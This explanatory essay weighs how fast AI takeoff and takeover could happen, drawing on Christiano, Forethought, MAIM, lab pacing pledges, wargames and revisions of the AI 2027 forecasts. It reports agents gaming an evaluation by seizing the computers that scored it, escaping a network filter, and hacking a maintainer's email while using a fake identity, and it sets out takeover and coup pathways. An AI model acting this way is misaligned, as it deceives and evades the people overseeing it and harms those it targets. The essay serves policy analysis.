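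In the published lectures, Christiano and Wiblin describe a takeover as AI systems making the important decisions that people make today, with nobody able to stop them. A president who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military. This is a form of strategic autonomy held by the AI systems.

The second lecture covers how they might get there. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, Christiano expects that if progress continues as it has since 2018, within four years there could be billions of AI systems that think far faster than people and outperform the best of them at everything. He expects these systems to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons, but says less about money. An AI wouldn't have to win through any one of these channels. 24 Chasa's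 *Експерт от OpenAI* relays a sequence in which AI takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, takes over other organisations and recruits human allies, with each success making the next one easier.

Part of Christiano's evidence is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a hacking test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the test was scored. They ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks this followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

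*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a Claude agent that treated a person as an obstacle during an AISI evaluation. The agent posted malicious code to a software project and met resistance from the project's maintainer. It then hid what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email and created a second identity that posed as a user and supported its request. Nobody had to teach the agent to combine intrusion with social pressure, although getting one volunteer to accept some code is far easier than getting a defence ministry to give up its weapons.

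Christiano also thinks that people would find it hard to organise a response. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that if a government tried to shut AI systems down, the AI could turn groups with conflicting aims against each other, and ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. This is a less ambitious use of persuasion than winning an election, because the AI needs to create only enough doubt to delay a decision, perhaps by a few weeks, while it does something else. Switching off AI would also put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals kept using it.

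The argument depends heavily on the claim that a failure inside one company could escalate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that many people don't believe this and that it is a key point of disagreement for them. He agrees with Christiano that it could happen, because an AI that took over its grading system might need to protect that control, first from the company and then from everyone else. But he also says the process might stop if the AI got its high score and sought no further control, decided the risks were too great, or made a mistake that people noticed in time. In the July incident, the agents already had what they needed once they controlled the evaluation, and it is unclear what would have led them to go on to control a government.

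Christiano told the Toronto audience that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply a probability, and that his own figure for developing AI as fast as possible was something like a coin flip. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover within the same year nearer 10% than 1%.

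If a takeover needs superintelligence, those two numbers imply roughly a 30% chance that a superintelligence built within the year would also take over before the year ended. It would then have perhaps only a few months to turn its abilities into power, compared with the two and a half years or so between superintelligence and the killing of humanity in AI 2027. Part of the difference is that a takeover in Christiano's sense doesn't require robots to have replaced people, since workers could keep the power stations running for an AI they could no longer overrule.

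### Decades of research in a few years

Another argument for speed is that AI might invent ways around the slow steps. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. If so, the leading lab could soon have technologies nobody else had.

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and other researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. Its authors include both prominent critics of the labs and senior people inside them. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The paper cautions that supply chains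 can hold back physical change even when research is moving fast.

The Covid-19 vaccines show that testing and distributing an invention can take far longer than designing it. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials took until December, and distributing vaccines to most of the world took well over another year. Designing the vaccine in minutes instead of days would hardly have changed when people were vaccinated.

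A lab or an AI planning a coup wouldn't wait for regulatory approval to use new weapons, but it would need to test them, and a failed first use would have severe consequences. Good simulations could replace some tests, but simulating a weapon that depends on new physics or biology would require data from new experiments. Faster research therefore speeds up this route to power most when the new technology is software or can be made in existing factories.

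### Coups that need fewer people

The people who control AI may use it to seize power themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could let them do so without the soldiers who have had to obey and the officials who have had to keep the government running. A coup can fail if enough of these people refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do the soldiers' and officials' jobs might not refuse such orders.

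Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could exploit this. A head of state could deploy military and government AI that obeys him personally rather than the law. Someone inside a lab could give its models a secret loyalty, which might persist after armies and ministries start using them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons development and strategy. A large internal lead would give a lab's leaders this kind of access.

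A plot with fewer participants is also easier to hide. If each person involved independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot with 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one with 20 people would have an 82% chance. Real plotters choose people they trust, so these figures only illustrate the effect, but it is large.

Better alignment doesn't remove this risk, because an AI that reliably does what its operators want would be more useful to plotters than one that might betray them. Protection would have to come from what the AI refuses to do and from other people's ability to check whose orders it follows.

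A coup can take a few days, but preparing for it could take years, because an army must first have enough autonomous weapons that its human soldiers can't easily stop them. Forethought thinks a partly robotic army could be enough, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the rest of the armed forces didn't intervene. AI systems could be made secretly loyal to the plotters long before then, and nothing visible would happen until the plotters used that loyalty. Governments watching for a sudden attack could therefore miss the stage when a coup is easiest to prevent.

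There is no direct evidence that anyone has tried to seize power with a frontier model. The argument that a small group could do so rests on the history of coups and on the assumption that armies will give AI the authority to use force. If armies keep people in charge of enough weapons, a small group with excellent AI would still face thousands of soldiers who could refuse to take part.

### AI as a normal technology

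Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with most of the forecasts above. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, but over decades. It distinguishes three stages: inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. A breakthrough speeds up invention, but adoption depends on how quickly people learn new skills and organisations change their procedures, and it may also require changes in the law.

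Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little for about 40 years after the first power stations opened, because they first had to be redesigned around electric motors. They also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine or the military, because organisations there demand evidence of reliability before they let a system act by itself.

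They also object to equating intelligence with power. People became powerful mainly through tools and institutions, and they will have AI tools too. An AI with better ideas than any human might still lack the access and authority to carry them out.

This is a good argument against a lead quickly becoming power through channels that need an institution's consent. A hospital won't replace its staff within a month of a lab training a better model, and an army is unlikely to give that model control of its weapons. The argument is weaker against hacking, which doesn't require the victim to adopt anything. It also doesn't apply well to the labs themselves. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their researchers' way of working within months, and in Christiano's scenario the first organisation to lose control is an AI company.

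Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation result is some evidence against this, since the donors gave away real money. But many donors are happy to have given, so persuading someone to donate isn't the same as persuading an official to hand over power or a soldier to desert.

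Crises can also make institutions move faster. In March 2020, the US government enacted a relief package worth about $2 trillion two weeks after declaring a national emergency. A government that feared losing a war to a rival with better AI might give its own models far more authority and do so far sooner than it would in peacetime. The electrification of factories is a poor guide to such a decision because factories that were slow to install motors did not face the threat of conquest.

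### How the delays compare with a lab's lead

Within weeks, a lab could break into networks, spread confusion, persuade a few officials and spend money it already has. Changing a government through elections, building chip factories, automating an army and replacing human workers with robots would probably take years. The estimates for robots are the least certain, because Forethought's later stages depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

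A short lead is most valuable in the channels where these delays are shortest. If a rival stays three months behind, the leader can use an advantage in hacking before the rival has it, but both will have similar robot designs long before either has a billion robots. To benefit from a short lead in the slower channels, the leader would first have to use the faster ones, for example by sabotaging the rival or persuading its own government to stop the rival's work.

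The quickest way to gain strategic autonomy is thus to work through institutions that already have power. A lab's leaders or its AI might plausibly gain control of a government's decisions within months if that government trusted the lab's systems and had few independent sources of advice. Defeating a government that refused to cooperate would be much harder, and would take years of physical build-up unless the country's weapons already depended on the AI or the AI found a technology that made the build-up unnecessary.

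## Reactions of rivals and governments

A lab keeps a large internal lead only if nobody who could interfere does so. How quickly the lead could become power over events therefore depends partly on when outsiders notice it and how long they take to act. Suppose getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes nine months, as in AI 2027's race ending. If a legislature learns of the takeoff after four months and needs six more to pass a law, the law passes a month after superintelligence arrives. If the takeoff lasts three years instead, the legislature has more than two years after passing the law to enforce it and correct its mistakes.

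Reactions can also speed a lab up. A government that fears losing to a rival might give its leading lab more chips and waive the rules that slow it down.

### Government control of a lab

Governments can seize companies very quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills overnight to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. A president could probably take formal control of an AI lab as fast, but if the lab's research were running at 25 times its normal speed, it would make nearly four years of normal algorithmic progress in the eight weeks the court took to rule on the steel seizure.

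Using that control well takes longer. Officials would need people who understand the models, can tell whether the lab's staff are being honest, and can keep the best researchers from leaving. A government that started hiring such people only when a takeoff began would probably depend on the lab's account of what its AI could do.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times as fast, assuming that someone in the United States develops this first system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

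The forecasters' average was 28% and the experts' was 40%, which gives 34% overall. Participants also gave a range in which they were 90% confident that an ideal forecaster with all the available information would put the probability. On average, that range ran from 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% between five kinds of project:

| Form of government-led project | Probability | An objection that participants raised |
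|---|---|---|
| A consortium of several labs | 14% | Rival companies may work badly together |
| One private contractor | 9% | The government won't want to pick a winner |
| A government lab | 4% | Government labs are far behind in chips and talent |
| Nationalising a company partway through | 4% | Officials are more likely to act once they see impressive results |
| Legally compelling a company | 3% | Companies are already trying to build this |

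If the government did lead, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control the project.

Historical data suggest a higher figure, depending on which technologies one counts. Among 35 earlier American technologies that the organisers had classified, the government led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the important AI developments. Weighting the five categories equally gives 59%, with an interval from 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of these data, most of them only slightly. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind either, so the disagreement probably doesn't come from one side missing a fact.

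The 34% also differs from the chance that the government controls the AI when it matters most. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, but the joint committee of executives and officials doesn't form until the autumn. That scenario would probably count as a "no", even though the President ends up sharing control of superintelligence. Several participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it. Four also expected the tenfold speed-up to arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project. A fast takeoff therefore makes the government less likely to run an orderly project and more likely to take over a finished model in a hurry.

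### Sabotage by a rival state

A rival state might be able to sabotage an American lab, though it can't nationalise one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat already restrains any state that tries to reach superintelligence alone. Such a state could dominate its rivals if it keeps control of its AI, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait. Because sabotaging a data centre is much easier than protecting one, each state has to expect its own attempt to fail. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

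Their ladder of possible attacks has five levels:

1. spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

A lab couldn't escape this threat by moving underground once a takeoff had started. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the data centre during construction.

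A state that wants to sabotage a rival's lab also needs to prepare early. Hackers may spend months getting into a network before they can damage anything. Satellite photos wouldn't reveal a software intelligence explosion, because the lab uses the same buildings and chips as before. If the state already has spies inside the lab, as China does in AI 2027, even a takeoff of a few months leaves time for sabotage. Without spies, it might not learn of the lead until someone uses it.

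The attacks that are easiest to carry out also deter least. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. But a lab that blames a failed run on bad luck will try again without fearing sabotage. Covert sabotage can delay a lab, but deterrence requires the lab's government to know that somebody is prepared to attack. The attacker would also have to deal with several companies. If the best American labs are only a few months apart, disabling one would barely delay the country, and disabling all of them would be a much greater provocation.

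*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM could become dangerously unstable if labs learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, because only the threat of missile attacks would remain. Labs have already started to improve their defences. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company mainly wants to prevent theft of its models, with good reason, but the same work makes the less violent forms of sabotage harder.

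Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want states to agree on what each level of the escalation ladder means, put large data centres far from cities, allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and promise not to fortify their data centres. Their precedent for that promise is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

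In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that AI agents from American labs got into government websites in the United States and Australia. If an agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would urgently want to know whether Washington had ordered it, and the hotline could help it find out. The hotline makes a mistaken war less likely, but it doesn't change the pace of research because it doesn't limit anyone's training or let either country inspect the other's labs.

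### Slowing down together

Labs need less warning than anyone else because they see their own models first, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes this pressure on both companies and countries. They said the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research didn't yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

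Several labs voluntarily held back that summer. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, except that no formal agreement stopped anyone from overtaking. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it announced a broader pause. The Press Trust of India reported that this covered all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

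These pauses were short. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By mid-October most of its researchers were running several agents at once, so either the ban on tool use had ended or it didn't cover the models they were using. The pauses gave OpenAI time to fix specific security failures, but they don't seem to have interrupted its use of AI in research for long.

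On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the call had no visible effect on the pace by the end of October. METR's study of Anthropic found that the pace had roughly doubled, and KSL notes that the study covers the weeks before and after the essay.

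In November, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and is trying out a rule that a new frontier model can't help develop its successors for the first 14 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents these steps as experiments and not as permanent commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

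If Anthropic works at twice its former speed but completely loses six weeks of a year, it still makes about 21 months of progress at the old pace in that year. The true loss is smaller, because the company is continuing its smaller-scale research. Moving over 100 people away from capabilities work may matter more in the long run, if they stay in their new jobs.

Amodei also wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The effect depends on how often a lab produces such models. Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models in METR's study roughly six weeks apart. The next table assumes that each was capable enough to trigger the wait and that the lab makes no progress while it waits.

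| Waiting period | Time between models | Speed compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks | 100% |
| 14 days | 8 weeks | 75% |
| 60 days | 15 weeks | 41% |
| 90 days | 19 weeks | 32% |

In practice the slowdown would be less severe, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But the proposal could still matter a great deal in a fast takeoff. AI 2027's takeoff forecast has three gaps between its milestones, which together last about ten months. One wait at the start of each gap would add six to nine months.

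A lab that waited 90 days by itself would lose a three-month lead, but if all labs waited, the gaps between them would stay the same. This is the main argument for requiring the wait by law rather than relying on voluntary promises. Competitors that agree to slow down may also be breaking antitrust law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

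OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal hours after Amodei's. It would limit how much smarter than people an AI may become, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before moving to the next level. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which indicates how well it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that labs calculate perplexity differently. Perplexity would also miss some of the most important progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. The proposal doesn't specify what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

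Google has also supported a slower pace, and its AI leader Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep people in control of AI. Meanwhile, the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The models were probably well into development before anyone called for a slowdown, so their release doesn't prove that Google ignored the call. Even so, customers and competitors would have seen no pause in public AI progress that autumn.

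David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", because large labs can afford fixed costs that smaller developers can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports his objection and also reports that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, eleven weeks is more than half the time between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one.

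### Sight of internal models

All of these responses require someone outside the lab to know what its best models can do. Commenting on METR's study, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that because most of the research happens inside frontier labs, policymakers find it hard to tell how fast AI is progressing.

Many rules apply only when a company releases a model, which is too late to help. In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. Such a rule can widen the gap between internal and public models, because it delays public access while leaving the lab free to use the model for research. Anthropic's decision to hold back new public releases until it is better at detecting misuse has the same side effect, though it may be sensible for other reasons.

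California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers internal use. The largest developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Quarterly summaries would be frequent enough if a takeoff lasted several years. But in the AI 2027 scenario, a company could create a superhuman AI researcher just after filing one summary and be most of the way to a superintelligent one by the next.

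Amodei's proposals would require companies to assess risks earlier, when they start training a new frontier model and again when they start using it internally. Regulators could block either step, as well as the release. He would let a qualified agency set the capability thresholds and doesn't suggest any values himself.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports these requirements but doubts that they would constrain companies. A company can write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from the policy it uses to run the company. The video-startup founder Brivael Le Pogam worries instead that Amodei says a lot about keeping AI under control but nothing about the officials who could switch it off. An agency that could stop one lab and let another continue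 would have a large influence over who gets superintelligence first.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company, could notice a change much sooner than a regulator who reads quarterly reports. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. The company hopes to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems.

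This new arrangement is separate from METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's acceleration. Its terms are more generous, but Anthropic can still redact some details of its models' architecture. Mowshowitz thinks labs are already giving less than the employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Even evaluators with full access can only warn people, not stop a training run.

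Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company could withdraw just when outside evaluation of its models mattered most, and this pledge does not limit how fast a lab may advance.

A fast takeoff leaves little time to create any of these arrangements. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Evaluators who already have office space, system access and a contact to report to could raise the alarm in days. Finding evaluators, agreeing on their access and passing a law that lets someone act on their warning could easily take a year.

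### Wargames

Nobody has experienced a takeoff, so researchers have asked people to act one out. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, typically four teams play governments such as the United States and China and the companies developing AI. According to Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, the game's facilitators have noticed that races between companies generally develop, and that the companies often stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. These results give some support to MAIM's assumption that a state won't quietly accept defeat, although players can attack a data centre much more easily than a real state could.

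The AI Futures Project's exercises are similar, but somebody also plays the AI. That player draws the AI's goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals, and the other players don't have to be told which. Kokotajlo says the exercises often produce upheaval followed by a grand treaty. The result can depend heavily on which government is competent. In one exercise, an unusually worried and capable US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the worried and capable government was China's, and the AIs won easily. China had less leverage over the United States, where the leading labs were, than the United States had over everyone else.

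A single game can be very useful if it reveals a move that a plan has overlooked. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, claims that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. A game is a harsher test because the opponents are trying to win. A person playing Agent-4, for example, would probably have resisted the shutdown that it accepts in AI 2027's original slowdown ending. *Rehearsing the future* similarly argues that playing an adversary or an ally exposes blind spots that are hard to find by discussing strategy from one's own side.

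Games can't show how likely any of these events are. The players choose moves without risking their careers or their cities, and many of them already take AI risk seriously. The organisers decide how fast AI improves and whether an attack works. In the US military's Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper, who commanded the enemy side, sank 16 American warships with a surprise attack by missiles and small boats. The attack exposed a serious weakness, but the organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do, and the American side won under those rules.

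Counting outcomes over many games doesn't solve this. If 15 of the roughly 25 exercises behind AI 2027 had ended in a treaty, the real chance of a treaty could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, even if each exercise had been a fair random sample of possible futures. Playing another hundred games would narrow that range without making it more trustworthy, because the same group designed the games and they all shared the same assumptions about AI.

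## The forecasts' record and revisions

Dated forecasts, unlike wargames, can be checked against events. By November 2026, AI 2027 was nineteen months old, so people could compare its account of 2025 and most of 2026 with what had happened. Its authors and critics have graded its dated predictions, compared its curves with measured trends, looked for errors in the model behind it, and compared its authors with other forecasters.

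### Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI year by year. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT existed. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten found it mostly right, with three notable errors. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

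This is a good record for a five-year forecast, although the grader, Scott Alexander, was working on AI 2027 at the time. Kokotajlo expected a capability and a government's decision to come later than they did, and he expected an effect on society too soon.

He has acknowledged that AI 2027 is more speculative than *What 2026 Looks Like*. The earlier post extended fairly ordinary trends, while AI 2027 does so for only about two years before the intelligence explosion begins. His record is therefore a better reason to trust AI 2027's forecasts for the period before the explosion than those for the period after it starts.

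### Grading AI 2027

An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. But AI 2027 had come out only in April, so five months of predicted progress took six, a pace of 83% on the predictions that were easiest to get right.

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own grading of the scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog in February 2026, and concluded that the quantities in it were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In this kind of grading, graders divide each quantity's actual change by its predicted change. If a benchmark score was predicted to rise from 60 to 80 in a year but reached only 73, its pace is 65%. The graders then combine the figures for all the quantities into one.

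The 65% average depends heavily on which measures it includes. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speed-up of research, which matters most for the rest of the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted amount, while the leading lab's revenue was 80% of the prediction. Those two measures alone average under 50%. One of the graders replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That makes the scenario's account of AI's usefulness look more accurate, but a company can earn a lot from customers without speeding up its own research.

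In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% for its calculations, up from 65%. It also dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and began to estimate the research speed-up from internal models separately from the speed-up from public ones. Because of these changes, the rise doesn't by itself show that AI progress had become faster.

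The authors turn a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, the superhuman coder (SC) appears in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 23 months become 31, which gives November 2027, and at 65% they become 35, which gives March 2028. The August update gives an earlier date, mid-2027, for the Automated Coder (AC), presumably because this milestone is easier to reach. Stretching the timeline assumes that events will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. That is a strange assumption about an acceleration, because if AI isn't speeding up research as much as expected, the shortfall should grow.

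The authors also graded predictions that they couldn't express as numbers. They thought the scenario's section on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They still considered its estimates of China's position reasonable: about six months behind, with 12% of the world's AI computing power. Other predictions failed:

- China's government doesn't seem to have merged its companies' AI research, which it begins to do in the scenario in mid-2026.
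- The leading labs don't have the security that AI 2027 gave OpenBrain. Lifland and his co-authors point out that the labs aren't yet secure against their own AI agents.
- The survey they had chosen to measure public attention to AI showed no increase. This was their largest numerical error, though they suspect that they chose a poor survey.
- The leading American lab was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The AI Futures Project now puts the lead at zero to two months.

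One reader of the grading doubted that any company was in the lead, since different labs were ahead in different areas. The failed predictions mostly concern politics, security and how far apart the companies are. AI 2027 has been more accurate about what AI can do than about how people and institutions respond to it.

### titotal's critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the model that AI 2027 had used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The model extrapolated METR's time horizons and placed a large share of its probability on a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

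titotal's main objection was that this curve reaches an infinite time horizon within a few years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The later doublings take 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 45 months. The next table shows how long AI would take to reach a time horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours.

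| Time horizon at the start | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 years 1 month | 3 years 1 month |
| 15 seconds | 8 years 4 months | 3 years 5 months |

Starting with an AI that is 60 times worse delays the result by more than two years on the ordinary exponential curve, but by four months on the superexponential one. A forecast based on the superexponential curve therefore depends mostly on the 10%, which was chosen by judgement.

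titotal also argued that the curve fits past data badly. METR's estimates run from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. This is nearly 11 doublings in six years. If the doublings shorten by 10% each time and the next one takes 4.5 months, the previous 11 should have taken about eight years. Shortening them by about 6% would match the six years. With that number, an AI starting at 15 minutes would need about four years to reach the ten-year horizon, almost a year longer than with 10%. A check with only two data points can't establish the right curve, but it shows how much a small change in the assumption matters.

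Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and told titotal he would change the write-up. They still disagreed about method, especially about how much weight to give a model made largely of guesses. The model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 was the better forecast.

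The model that replaced it in December 2025 still allowed time horizons to grow superexponentially. Kwa found that this assumption alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, so titotal's point about sensitivity still applied.

The AI Futures Project thinks growth in AI time horizons must eventually be superexponential because a superhuman AI would have an infinite time horizon. A reader of its blog replied that no person works on one task for longer than a career. If engineers spend a quarter of a 40-year career on engineering itself, a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Reaching it from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 would take about 12 doublings. At four months each, that is four years, or late 2029, without any further acceleration. A superhuman horizon this decade therefore doesn't require superexponential growth, although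 one in 2027 would require faster growth than the recent trend.

By August 2026 the authors counted the unclear horizon requirement and the dispute over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of their method, which is why they added the estimates based on coding speed-ups and revenue.

### How the dates moved

The revisions are easy to misread because they change the milestones as well as the dates. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) normally comes later than either because it must do the whole research job.

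| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 (for the intelligence explosion) | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates from coding speed-ups and revenue |
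| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 (previously about the end of 2028) | 2027 (previously about 2030) | METR's study of Anthropic |

In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Lifland's own median moved only about two years later, because he had already allowed for errors in the old model. That figure understates the change, because his new date was for an easier milestone than his old one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news reports made substantial mistakes about the revision. A forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing whether it comes from the model or from one of its authors, and which milestone it refers to.

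AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of this. METR had published a new version of its time horizons with a faster trend, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on that trend. In response, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this brings his forecast date for the Automated Coder forward by about six months. He based this change on his impression of the model, not on a measurement, so the forecast still depends a good deal on judgement.

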